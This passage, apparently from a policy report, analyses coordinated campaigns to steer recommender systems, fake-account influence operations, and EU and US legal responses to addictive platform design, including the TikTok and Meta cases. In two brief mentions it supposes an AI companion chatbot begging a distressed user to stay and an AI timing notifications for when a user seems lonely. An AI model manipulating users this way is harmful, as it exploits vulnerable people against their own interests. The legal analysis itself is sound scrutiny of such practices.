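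Visible rules can reassure people who stay out of online discussions because they expect harassment. The notice affected who joined as well as how they behaved, so the improvement doesn't show that rude commenters became polite. The later Reddit trial of rules shown during drafting left participation about the same, which suggests that the effect depends on the community or on how it presents the rules.

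Other users try to change what the recommender shows people. Readers on TikTok, for example, have organised to interact more with books by marginalised authors, whom they believe the algorithm suppresses. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) analyses when such a campaign can work. Its model covers recommenders that infer one person's tastes from those of similar people. These systems look for broad patterns in a table of users' ratings, and with limited data they keep only the strongest, as measured by a number called a singular value.

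Suppose 90 readers rate a popular book 1, and 10 others rate a niche book 1. Neither group rates the other's book. The two patterns have strengths of √90 (about 9.5) and √10 (about 3.2). If the system keeps only patterns stronger than 4, it discards the niche readers' tastes and recommends the popular book to everyone.

Now suppose 40 of the 90 also rate the niche book. The weaker pattern's strength depends on the rating they give:

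| Rating from the 40 | Strength of the weaker pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | Everyone gets the popular book |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | Everyone gets the popular book |
| 0.6 | 4.1 | Niche readers get the niche book, and the rest get the popular one |
| Above 1 | Above 4 | The 40 also get the niche book, which they like less |

The campaign therefore has to exaggerate enough for the system to detect the minority, but not so much that the system classifies the helpers as members of it. Fedorova and colleagues give an algorithm for finding a suitable rating when one exists, but the group needs to share information to use it.

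They also tested the idea on records from Goodreads, a book-reviewing site. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books, then trained three more versions on altered records in which 80% of the readers of popular books had also started reading niche authors. The altered versions could give the targeted niche readers significantly better recommendations, with very little effect on overall accuracy. But no real readers took part, and few campaigns could recruit 80% of the mainstream audience. Smaller efforts may be common. In a survey of 100 users, 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds.

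### What makes outside steering wrong

Software posing as 40 readers could submit the same ratings of 0.6, and the recommender would respond the same way. The method would also work for a minority who like extremist videos. The ranking system's input can't explain why one campaign seems admirable and another fraudulent.

False identity matters because people treat the number of supporters as evidence. If 27,217 accounts praise a candidate, they look like thousands of people who made up their own minds, but one customer may have bought them all. A pseudonym doesn't have to mislead people in this way, because a dissident who posts under an invented name is still one person with one opinion. But a pseudonym does mislead people if it comes with invented experience, like that of the false trauma counsellor in the Reddit experiment.

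When influencers hide that they were paid for a post, their followers see a real person but may mistake the paid message for that person's own opinion. Clearly labelling the post as paid largely fixes this, whereas a fake account would no longer serve its purpose if it were labelled as fake.

Scale makes deception more harmful, but it doesn't make honest persuasion wrong. Activists who coordinate on Telegram and post as themselves are doing what campaign volunteers have long done. A large, well-funded group can still crowd out everyone else, which is a reason to limit campaign spending even when nobody lies.

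Who should bear responsibility depends partly on whether the platform profits. In the book example, the campaign raises total ratings from 100 to 124. Fedorova and colleagues show that a platform rewarded for engagement gains from such a campaign even when the participants see it as a protest. Fake accounts can also raise measured engagement, which gives a company a reason to be slow to look for them, but it also has a reason to remove them because advertisers want to reach real people. Using fake accounts to deceive people would be just as wrong on a site that made no money.

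### Who answers when an outsider exploits the ranking

Platform rules and advertising law cover different parts of the problem. Meta's rule on "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" targets networks that rely on fake accounts, regardless of whether the posts are paid for or true. Advertising law depends on whether someone paid. Since October 2025, a European Union regulation has required political advertisements to carry labels that name the sponsor. A paid influencer who posts under her own name without the required label can break this regulation while complying with Meta's rule. An unpaid volunteer with fifty fake accounts may break Meta's rule but not the regulation. TikTok bans paid political advertising, so any paid political post there is likely to be concealed.

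Enforcing either rule requires evidence from both platforms and prosecutors. A platform can see which accounts act together but not who paid the operator. Prosecutors can trace the payment but need the platform's records to connect it to the accounts. If the platform deletes the accounts, a seller of fake engagement can replace them, but a court can punish the customer.

The person who organises or knowingly funds a deceptive campaign should answer for it first, because the candidate who benefits may not have known about it. Before Romania's election rerun, videos by the candidate Victor Ponta received only a few thousand views but nearly 90,000 likes, and his campaign reported this as an attack by automated accounts, according to EDMO (2025). If candidates were liable for every fake like, an opponent could buy fake likes to discredit them.

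The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections, so the Commission can penalise TikTok for poor safeguards without proving who organised the Georgescu campaign. But a fake network getting through doesn't by itself prove that the safeguards were inadequate. For voters, a quick response matters as much as a later fine. Romania's telecoms regulator ran a stress test with platforms in March 2025, before the rerun, and EDMO reports that TikTok removed more than 16,000 fake accounts that were following Ponta after his team contacted the company.

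## Addictive design in European Union law

The Digital Services Act, which the European Commission is using to examine TikTok's role in the Romanian election, is also its main legal tool against addictive design, though the Act never uses that term. In August 2025, Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025) noted that EU law had no official definition of addictive design and that no EU act mentioned it, even in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles.

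Two proposals from the autumn of 2026 would change this: the KIDS Act, which concerns minors, and the Digital Fairness Act, which concerns consumers of all ages. They are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the articles that create rights and duties, as Fernandes and Palumbo point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026). Neither proposal will become law unless the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agree on the text, and they can rewrite it first. Until then, regulators have to rely on rules that legislators wrote mainly for other problems.

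### The Digital Services Act

The Act covers online platforms, meaning services that publish what their users post, and places extra duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. TikTok, Facebook and Instagram are all above this threshold. Netflix isn't an online platform in this sense because it chooses its own catalogue, so the Act's rules on interfaces don't apply to its autoplay.

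Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids platforms to design or run their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. A false "someone mentioned you" alert fits that description well. But the article exempts practices already covered by EU consumer law or data protection law. Most of what a platform does to its users is also something a business does to consumers, so the exception could exempt much of what the article forbids. The article still has some force, since in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly because anyone could buy the blue tick that had once marked accounts whose identity the company had checked. But that case was about deception, and a platform can keep people scrolling without telling them anything false.

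Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions which main criteria their recommender systems use, why some count for more than others, and how users can change them, if the platform allows it. A few paragraphs can meet this requirement without the kind of numerical weights that X has published. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using a person's data to predict their tastes or behaviour. A newest-first feed would qualify. But platforms may keep the profiled feed as the default, and a feed without profiling can still scroll endlessly and play every video automatically.

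Article 28 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms that minors can use to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. The article doesn't name specific design features, but the Commission's July 2025 guidelines recommend turning off streaks, autoplay and push notifications by default for minors. The guidelines aren't binding and don't cover adults.

The Commission has relied mostly on Articles 34 and 35 in its cases on addictive design. These require the largest platforms to assess serious risks at least once a year and to reduce them, a duty also at issue in the Romanian case. The risks fall into four categories, the last of which includes serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026) argues that designs built to maximise engagement belong in this category if they can have addictive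 effects. This reading is supported by Recital 83, which mentions interfaces that may "stimulate behavioural addictions". A recital can guide the interpretation of an article but creates no duty by itself.

Articles 34 and 35 regulate how a company manages risk. To establish a breach, the Commission has to show that the company assessed a serious risk badly or did too little about it, but not that autoplay harmed a particular person. The drawback is that the articles don't make any feature unlawful in itself, so each case depends on one company's risk reports. They also don't apply to smaller services.

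The Act allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. If Meta's revenue continued for a full year at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum fine would be about $15.5 billion, close to what the company agreed to pay the American states.

### Consumer law and the AI Act

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 applies to every business that deals with consumers, online or offline. A directive sets rules that each member state writes into its own law, and national authorities and courts enforce them. Under the general test, a practice is unfair if it meets two conditions:

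- It falls short of professional diligence, the skill and care that people can reasonably expect from an honest trader.
- It materially distorts the average consumer's economic behaviour, or is likely to, by leading her to make a "transactional decision" she would not otherwise have made.

The directive also bans aggressive practices. These include undue influence, which means using a position of power to pressure a consumer in a way that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision.

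The directive defines a transactional decision as one about buying, paying for, keeping or disposing of a product, or about exercising a contractual right. Watching another twenty videos on a free app does not obviously fit this definition. In its 2021 guidance, the Commission took the view that continuing to use a service, for instance by scrolling through a feed, is also a transactional decision. But the guidance doesn't bind the courts, so a company can dispute this interpretation.

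Esposito and Ferreira (2025), in *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice*, argue that the directive should already prohibit what they call hyper-engaging dark patterns, either as undue influence or under the general test. Undue influence fits a streak counter, which pressures the user, fairly well, but it fits endless scroll less well because the feed just continues. The general test doesn't require pressure, but an authority applying it would have to say what a careful trader would do instead, when most of the industry uses the same features.

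Companies have used the breadth of these rules to argue against new ones. Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission that existing law already addresses the harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) agrees that consumer law often already prohibits deceptive design, but argues that the practices spread anyway because regulators had to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments. She works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a group that has campaigned for stricter rules.

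The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation, in force since February 2025, is harder still to apply. Someone relying on it has to show four things:

1. An AI system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or effect was to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, they made a decision they would not otherwise have made.
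4. The decision caused someone significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers AI systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation. It also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm.

Petrie-Flom Center (2025) notes that EU law does not define "manipulation" and concludes that the AI Act does not cover the everyday influence of algorithms such as those behind video feeds. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the Act's ban on manipulative techniques does not exempt feeds, and a recommender can be an AI system. However, the ban requires significant harm, which is hard to show from an hour lost to videos. Months of lost sleep would be stronger evidence, but someone would still have to show that a manipulative technique caused the loss, and not just videos the person liked. The ban seems more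 likely to apply to a companion chatbot that begs a distressed user to stay than to a feed.

### The Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta

In April 2024, TikTok launched a version of its app in France and Spain that gave users points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for rewards such as gift vouchers. The Commission opened proceedings because TikTok had not first assessed the risks, especially the risk of addictive effects. TikTok withdrew the programme and promised not to bring it back, and in August 2024 the Commission made that promise legally binding. The case shows that the Act can quickly stop a company from paying people to use an app. But because TikTok settled, the Commission never ruled on whether such payments break the law.

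On 6 February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's basic design breached the Act. According to *Beyond Transparency*, this was the first time the EU had treated addictive design as a violation in its own right. The Commission named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), it argues that TikTok did not adequately assess or reduce the risk that these features would push people towards compulsive or prolonged use and harm their well-being.

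The Commission accused TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. It considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and thought the parental controls required too much time and skill from parents. The changes it suggested included phasing out infinite scroll, adapting the recommender, and introducing effective breaks, including at night. TikTok called the findings categorically false and meritless and said it would challenge them.

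The Commission has good reason to look at the features together, because they can reinforce one another in ways that an experiment on a single feature would miss. But a case against the whole design makes it harder for TikTok to know which change would be enough.

The Commission followed with preliminary findings on Facebook and Instagram in July 2026. It had opened that investigation in May 2024, concerned that the two services might stimulate behavioural addictions in children and lead them into "rabbit holes", in which a recommender keeps supplying more of the same kind of content. In November 2026, it issued a preliminary finding about rabbit holes on TikTok. Rabbit holes depend on what the recommender selects, so they would need a different remedy. If a girl lingers on a dieting video and the app then shows her dozens more, turning off autoplay won't help her much.

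A preliminary finding is provisional. The company can inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing. The Commission can then drop the case, accept binding commitments or decide that the company broke the law, and the company can challenge that decision in the EU's courts. The idea that infinite scroll can breach a duty to manage risk is therefore only the Commission's reading of the Act until the courts uphold such a decision.

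### The proposed KIDS Act

The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026 to protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems. According to its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, the act would limit the ability of children under 15 to open accounts on their own on certain social networks and video-sharing platforms. This age threshold would apply throughout the EU, where member states had begun to adopt different ones. Australia's ban, by comparison, covers everyone under 16.

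An age limit restricts who can open an account but doesn't change the service for a 16-year-old who has one, which is why the KIDS Act's provisions on addictive design matter. The age limit also affects adults, because a platform can't identify users under 15 without checking or estimating the ages of its other users too.

Some protections in the Digital Fairness Act also depend on age checks. For example, it would ban traders from targeting advertisements at minors by profiling them, but only where the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that someone is a minor. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that traders would not have to process extra personal data to find out, and that the proposal leaves age checks to the KIDS Act. If legislators weakened those checks, fewer traders would know which users are minors, so the advertising ban would apply to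 fewer of them.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. One reason the Commission gives for the change is that one text would replace 27 national versions. The change is also legally required before the Commission can enforce consumer law itself in some cases. For widespread infringements, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, as it already can under the Digital Services Act.

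The proposal keeps the existing test of unfairness but makes it easier to apply to engagement. Article 3(3) would confirm that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, 2026). A company could no longer defend a practice by saying that its users had bought nothing. The authority would still have to show that the practice was unfair and likely to change what the average user does.

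Under Article 5(4)(c), breaking any of the specific new duties in the chapter on digital fairness would automatically be unfair. If the law requires an off switch and a company doesn't provide one, nobody would have to prove that the missing switch kept anyone online longer.

Article 10 would ban interfaces designed or run in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". Its wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but it would apply to every trader with an online interface, including streaming services and games. It would therefore close the gap left by the exception for consumer law. Because of the word "likely", an authority could act on evidence of how an interface tends to work, without having to find people the interface had already misled.

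A blacklist of ten deceptive practices would accompany the general ban. The list includes fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and needlessly complicated ways of refusing something. Blacklisted practices would be unlawful in all circumstances, and the Commission could add new ones without another full law. Article 29 would ban conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the digital rules.

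It is somewhat uncertain how well the proposal would protect vulnerable users. Sibony and colleagues welcome that Article 5(3) recognises vulnerability arising from personal circumstances as well as from age or disability. But the text refers to circumstances "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Domínguez de Olazábal counts ordinary exhaustion and loneliness among the conditions that change how people respond to commercial pressure. An alert timed for a lonely Sunday evening might exploit loneliness that falls short of the proposal's standard of gravity.

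The rules on paid posts also have a gap. The proposal would require influencers to label each paid message as an "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration", but it defines influencers as traders who use their popularity to promote products for payment. The rule may therefore not cover a platform that pays popular users simply to post more, as in the models of spreading activity, if their posts don't promote anything.

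The Commission estimates in its impact assessment that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, according to Domínguez de Olazábal. That is about €30 per person in the EU. The estimate includes the value of lost time. It covers the whole proposal, from price tricks to influencer marketing, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit would come from the rules on addictive design.

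The proposed rules would start to apply 12 months after the law enters into force. The Digital Services Act took 22 months from proposal to adoption. If this law takes as long, companies would have to comply from about autumn 2029.

### Should addictive features start switched on?

Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI. In most cases, companies would only have to let users switch these features off. The Commission considered a stricter rule that would turn off attention-maximising features by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that it rejected this rule partly over concerns that it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience.

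The concern about business models is weak by itself. If a company would lose money because few people turned autoplay on, much of that money came from viewing that users hadn't asked for. Legislators may still care about the loss, and CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) lists competitiveness among the concerns that the new law has to balance. But this economic argument doesn't show that users are better off with the features on.

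Consumer experience is a better reason. Someone playing music while she cooks wants the next song to start, and a rule that stopped it would irritate her until she found the setting. Most people leave defaults alone, so the Commission's rule leaves autoplay on for some people who don't want it, and the stricter rule turns it off for some who would enjoy it. The sizes of these groups probably differ by feature, so it is hard to justify a single default, on or off, for every feature.

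Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that people enjoy engaging services, but replies that this is little evidence of whether they want companies to keep testing ways to hold them online longer than they intended. In the Commission's own consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted consumers to opt in to such features instead of getting them by default. Slaughter and May's *Digital Fairness Act* reports that 70% of respondents favoured binding rules. If those 70% are the same people who supported EU action, about 41% of all respondents wanted such features to be opt-in. Respondents chose to take part, so the results don't measure public opinion, but they give the Commission little support for saying that consumers would object to opting in.

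Domínguez de Olazábal also fears a repeat of cookie banners, the requests for consent to tracking on many websites. Companies made this legal protection hard to use, and people's frustration then became an argument for weakening privacy law. A separate switch for every feature in every app could have the same result. So could an opt-in rule, since companies would have good reason to keep asking people to turn the features on. The blacklist's ban on repeated requests would help in both cases, if authorities enforced it.

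Other critics think Article 17 goes too far. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the Commission cites no clinical evidence that these features cause it. It adds that defining addictive features by "compulsive" or "excessive" use assumes what it should prove, because books and television can also be hard to stop reading or watching.

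The point about diagnosis is right, but a law can restrict a design without showing that it causes an illness, as consumer law does with fake countdowns. The objection to the definition is more serious, because someone has to decide how much use is excessive. Allcott and colleagues' test, whether people would choose in advance to do without a feature, would give regulators something to measure. Until authorities adopt such a test, the uncertainty is a reason to prefer an off switch. If the law wrongly classes a harmless feature as addictive, an unnecessary switch does little damage, whereas turning the feature off for everyone might do a lot.

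For games, the objection concerns practices central to the product. Two trade bodies, Video Games Europe and the European Games Developer Federation, called the proposed limits on virtual currencies, retention mechanics and other practices unworkable and disproportionate, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026). A daily reward may be part of what players enjoy about a game, but under Article 17 those players can leave it on. The complaint is therefore stronger against the outright restrictions elsewhere in the proposal than against an off switch.

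Consumer groups also disagree about how much the proposal achieves. In *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), BEUC supports it for introducing clearer limits. Critics quoted in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) said that the Commission "chose to bow to the tech bros". A policy brief from DSA Observatory (2026) suggested in May that the law could blacklist some addictive practices along with deceptive ones. The Commission's proposal blacklists deceptive practices but relies on a switch for most addictive ones.

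### Could an off switch excuse manipulation?

If a regulator argued that a streak counter is manipulative under Article 10, the company could reply that legislators dealt with streaks in Article 17 and required only an off switch. On this reading, the specific rule displaces the general one, and a company that provides the switch has done all that the law requires.

The two articles are better read as addressing different things. Article 17 applies to a feature because of what it can encourage, even if the company is entirely honest about it, while Article 10 applies to deception and manipulation, which an off switch doesn't remove. A false alert that someone has mentioned a user deceives her even if she could have turned alerts off. Many users will also never find the switch, and those under the most pressure may be the least likely to use it.

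Domínguez de Olazábal thinks the relationship between these provisions needs clarifying, so that an off switch can't become "a convenient defense for manipulation". Parliament and the Council could do this with one sentence stating that compliance with Article 17 doesn't affect the application of Article 10 or the general ban on unfair practices.

In its case against TikTok in February 2026, the Commission objected to screen-time tools because users could easily dismiss them, and called for changes to the basic design. Nine months later, it proposed a law under which an off switch would usually be enough (Article 17). The two positions are compatible, because the duty to reduce serious risks applies only to the largest platforms, while Article 17 would also cover a small language app. Even so, a large platform could cite Article 17 as evidence that legislators consider a switch a proportionate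 response.

### One streak notification under present and proposed law

Marta, who is 35, uses a free video app with more than 45 million users in the EU. She has opened it 120 days in a row. At ten in the evening, the app sends her a message that says, "Your 120-day streak ends at midnight." The message is true, and the app turned streaks on when she joined.

The notification is probably lawful under current EU law. Article 28 of the Digital Services Act doesn't help Marta because she is an adult. Articles 27 and 38 concern the feed, so switching to a feed without profiling would leave her streak running. The company has to consider streaks when it assesses risks to users' well-being, but that doesn't give her a right to turn hers off. A national consumer authority could argue that the message applies undue pressure. It would have to persuade a court that opening a free app is a transactional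 decision and that the pressure significantly limits an average adult's ability to decide. The AI Act is relevant only if an AI system is involved and significant harm is likely.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would leave Marta's streak on but let her turn it off. Small changes to the case would alter the result.

| Version of the notification | Law in force | Digital Fairness Act as proposed |
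|---|---|---|
| True, and she can't turn streaks off | Probably lawful | Unlawful, because there is no off switch |
| True, with a clear off switch | Probably lawful | Satisfies Article 17, but Article 10 may still apply |
| True, but the app keeps asking her to turn streaks back on | Open to challenge | Unlawful if it matches the blacklisted practice of repeated requests |
| False, because the streak isn't about to end | Probably unlawful as a misleading practice | Unlawful as deception, and blacklisted if it counts as a fake notification |
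| True, but timed by AI for when she seems lonely | Possibly unfair, and banned by the AI Act only if all its conditions are met | Needs an off switch, and may be manipulative under Article 10 |

How the switch works could matter as much as whether it exists. If using the switch to turn off streaks erased Marta's 120 days, fear of losing them would discourage her from using it, just as it now discourages her from skipping a day. A regulator could argue that this undermines Article 17 and so breaches the rule against circumvention. The company might answer that a streak no longer exists once nobody is counting it. The company could avoid the dispute by keeping the number in her profile while stopping the count and the messages.

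## Lawsuits, feed laws and free speech in the United States, with China as a contrast

In the United States, most of the legal pressure on addictive design has come from lawsuits and state laws. The lawsuits apply old rules on negligence, misleading statements and public nuisance to features such as endless scroll, while the state laws regulate feeds directly. Both face challenges under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. The lawsuits must also overcome Section 230, a provision of a 1996 federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

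### Suing over the design

Section 230 bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a Facebook user libels someone in a post, the victim can sue the user but not Facebook.

Plaintiffs try to avoid Section 230 immunity by suing over what the company built. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed such a claim to proceed, by parents whose sons died in a speeding car. One of the boys had been using a Snapchat filter that displayed his speed. The parents blamed the filter, which Snap had made, and their case didn't depend on anything another user had posted.

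Feeds are a harder case because they consist of other people's posts. Suppose a 14-year-old watches dieting videos until 2 a.m. every night and falls ill. If her parents sue because the videos were harmful, Section 230 blocks the suit. If they sue because autoplay and endless scroll kept her awake, they can argue that the harm didn't depend on the content, since she would have lost as much sleep watching football videos. A claim that the recommender kept choosing dieting videos for her falls in between, because the company made the choice but the harm came from what the videos showed.

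Courts have disagreed about which claims can proceed. According to Legal Newsline, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in charge of the nationwide litigation, dismissed some claims under Section 230 and the First Amendment and let others proceed. Ruling feature by feature in 2023, she rejected claims over endless feeds and recommendation algorithms but kept claims over weak parental controls and age checks. In Los Angeles the same year, state judge Carolyn Kuhl allowed a general negligence claim, reasoning that the features allegedly hook users regardless of what they watch. The Los Angeles jury could therefore consider endless scroll.

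Reason (2026) objects that state attorneys general call speech "product design" to escape protections that have blocked their lawsuits for nearly two decades. The objection has some merit, since an endless feed wouldn't hook anyone without content. But researchers can separate a feature's effect from the content's by keeping the content the same. In the Netflix study, people watched less with autoplay off, although the catalogue hadn't changed. Evidence like this supports a claim about lost time or sleep much better than a claim about an eating disorder, for which the subject of the videos plainly matters.

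### The Los Angeles verdict

The first personal-injury case to reach a jury concerned a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, or by her initials, KGM. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health struggles. She sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, but TikTok and Snap settled before trial for undisclosed sums.

ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) explains that the plaintiff's lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay because of Section 230. They argued that these features could lead people to use the platforms longer and less deliberately. During the five-week trial, the companies repeatedly objected that the evidence was straying into content.

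Meta's main defence concerned causation. The company maintains that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Under California law, however, a plaintiff only has to show that the defendant's negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, meaning more than a trivial one, even if other causes contributed. Even so, nobody can observe how Kaley would have grown up without Instagram, so the jurors had to judge her history from testimony and records, without the comparison group an experiment would have.

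ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported that YouTube argued it isn't a social media platform. This is a weak answer to a claim about autoplay, which works the same way on videos by strangers, though it would be a good answer to a claim about pressure from friends.

On 25 March 2026, the jury found both companies negligent in designing features such as infinite scroll and autoplay and in not warning users about the risks (Scientific American, 2026). The jury awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. At its third-quarter rate, Meta takes in $6 million of revenue in about 12 minutes. But thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and a thousand awards of that size would cost $6 billion.

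Both companies asked Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused on 9 June, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube on 13 July. The detailed arguments follow in later filings, but the companies' objections at trial make Section 230 a likely issue. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, but a published decision by the appeals court would bind every trial court in California.

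### What Meta's staff wrote about time spent

Internal documents matter in these cases because they can show what a company knew. Many became public through a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico, in which the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) lists the following:

- Witnesses described a report from as early as 2018 in which Meta staff called autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications "addictive-like".
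- A May 2020 presentation about teenagers included a graphic with arrows leading from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" to "Less Time Spent". It also said that judgment and foresight depend on a part of the brain that is still immature in teenagers.
- An August 2022 presentation reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use. It put the share using the app at hours that probably displaced sleep at 7.4%.
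- A June 2023 presentation stated that engagement plays an especially large part in how Meta ranks content for teenagers.

The graphic about notifications conflicts with the year-long Facebook test in which people who received fewer notifications ended up using the site more. It may be wrong about the long run, but it is still evidence of what staff expected from sending more notifications. The 18.3% refers to behaviour that Meta's researchers associated with a problem, a much looser standard than a diagnosis.

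Lawyers suing a company pick the documents that help their case, and a slide may express one team's view. The 2018 report's date is therefore more damaging than its wording. It shows that staff had raised the concern years before the trial, and a company that keeps a feature after such a warning can't easily call the harm unforeseeable.

A company can also defend a risky design by saying that no reasonable alternative existed. Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms who testified in New Mexico, described several alternatives. Without removing any posts, Meta could ask users more often what they value, give less weight to impulsive reactions, or judge changes by their long-run effects instead of by very short experiments.

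### New Mexico's judge leaves the feed alone

New Mexico's case against Meta had two parts. In March 2026, a jury decided that the company had misled young users about the risks of its platforms. The jurors estimated that 75,000 people under 18 had used a platform because they hadn't been properly informed of the alleged risks, or would have stayed away if they had been. They applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each person, for a total of $375 million.

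Judge Bryan Biedscheid then decided without a jury whether Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal term for an unreasonable interference with the health or safety of the community. On this claim, the state didn't have to prove what caused any one child's illness. Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, used a 2023 survey of students and published research to estimate that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. A survey taken at one time can't by itself show whether heavy use came before the distress, and the estimate covers every social media company. Biedscheid found that Meta shared responsibility with others and had to repair only its own share of the harm.

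In his ruling of 6 August, the judge compared the platforms to factories and the harm to pollution. According to PBS (2026), he ordered Meta to pay $567 million, limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, restrict its AI chatbots and display warnings. The order applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline for these measures. Meta said it would appeal.

The New Mexico Department of Justice had argued that the case was about Meta's own conduct, and the court agreed that Section 230 didn't shield the company from liability. But Biedscheid declined the state's request to make Meta remove infinite scroll and autoplay. According to Tech Policy Press, he said that such an order could put Meta at an unreasonable competitive disadvantage, and that it might violate the First Amendment and Section 230 because these features directly affect how content appears. He thought that rules on features used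 across the industry should come from legislators or the executive. PPC Land reported that he also refused to order any change to the recommendation algorithm, calling the state's proposals "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable".

The distinction between design and content thus held up at trial but did not secure the remedy the state most wanted. A court can make a company pay for the effects of a feature without telling it how to arrange a feed. Large enough damages might still push Meta to change the feature, which is one reason critics regard these lawsuits as an indirect restriction on speech.

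In October 2026, another judge in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay a larger sum, $25 billion, for misleading Facebook users about matters including privacy, misinformation and hate speech, as Hendricks (2026) reported in *'No corporation is too powerful'*. That case has little bearing on whether a design can be addictive.

### Settlements before the federal juries could decide

About 1,200 school districts, including those of Los Angeles and New York City, have sued social media companies in federal court. They want compensation for what they say they have spent dealing with harm to students. The judge and the parties chose Breathitt County, a rural Kentucky district with about 1,600 students, as the first test case. The district also wanted a court order to make Meta's products less addictive, according to JURIST's *Meta settles first lawsuit over harm to children's mental health* (2026).

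The trial was due to start in June 2026, but all four companies settled in May. The agreement covers only Breathitt (Fortune, 2026) and is worth $27 million, or about $17,000 per student, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord*. The companies may have paid so much to one small district partly to avoid a verdict that the other 1,200 could cite. The legal question in those cases remains undecided.

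The states' own trial against Meta began in Oakland on 18 August, after Gonzalez Rogers mostly denied both sides' requests to decide the case without one. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the company cared most about how often and how long people used its products, even at the expense of their wellbeing (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The settlement ended the trial after about a week. Gonzalez Rogers approved it, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

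The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the main terms. For users under 18, Meta will set a daily limit of two hours and block access from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. It will hold back notifications by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours. Teenagers will be able to choose a feed that isn't personalised. EPIC, a privacy group, adds that they can also turn off autoplay, and that parents can make either choice the default. Endless scroll and personalised ranking therefore remain unless somebody changes the setting.

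Because Meta agreed to these terms, no court had to rule on whether a state could impose them. About 30% of the money depends on TikTok and YouTube accepting similar restrictions and making payments of their own. If other platforms agree to similar terms, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour and the night block grows to nine hours. A company that restricts its service alone may lose users to rivals, and these conditions partly address that worry, which had held Biedscheid back.

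Florida, New Mexico and Texas are not among the 47 states in the settlement. The settlement also leaves the personal-injury and school-district cases open, as PPC Land points out.

### The feed laws of California and New York

California and New York had already passed the kind of rule that Biedscheid thought should come from legislators. In 2024, California enacted SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, and New York enacted its SAFE for Kids Act.

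Both laws broadly define an "addictive feed" as one that recommends or orders users' posts based on information associated with the user or her device. Exceptions include posts she searches for and accounts she has chosen to follow, so a newest-first feed of those accounts is allowed.

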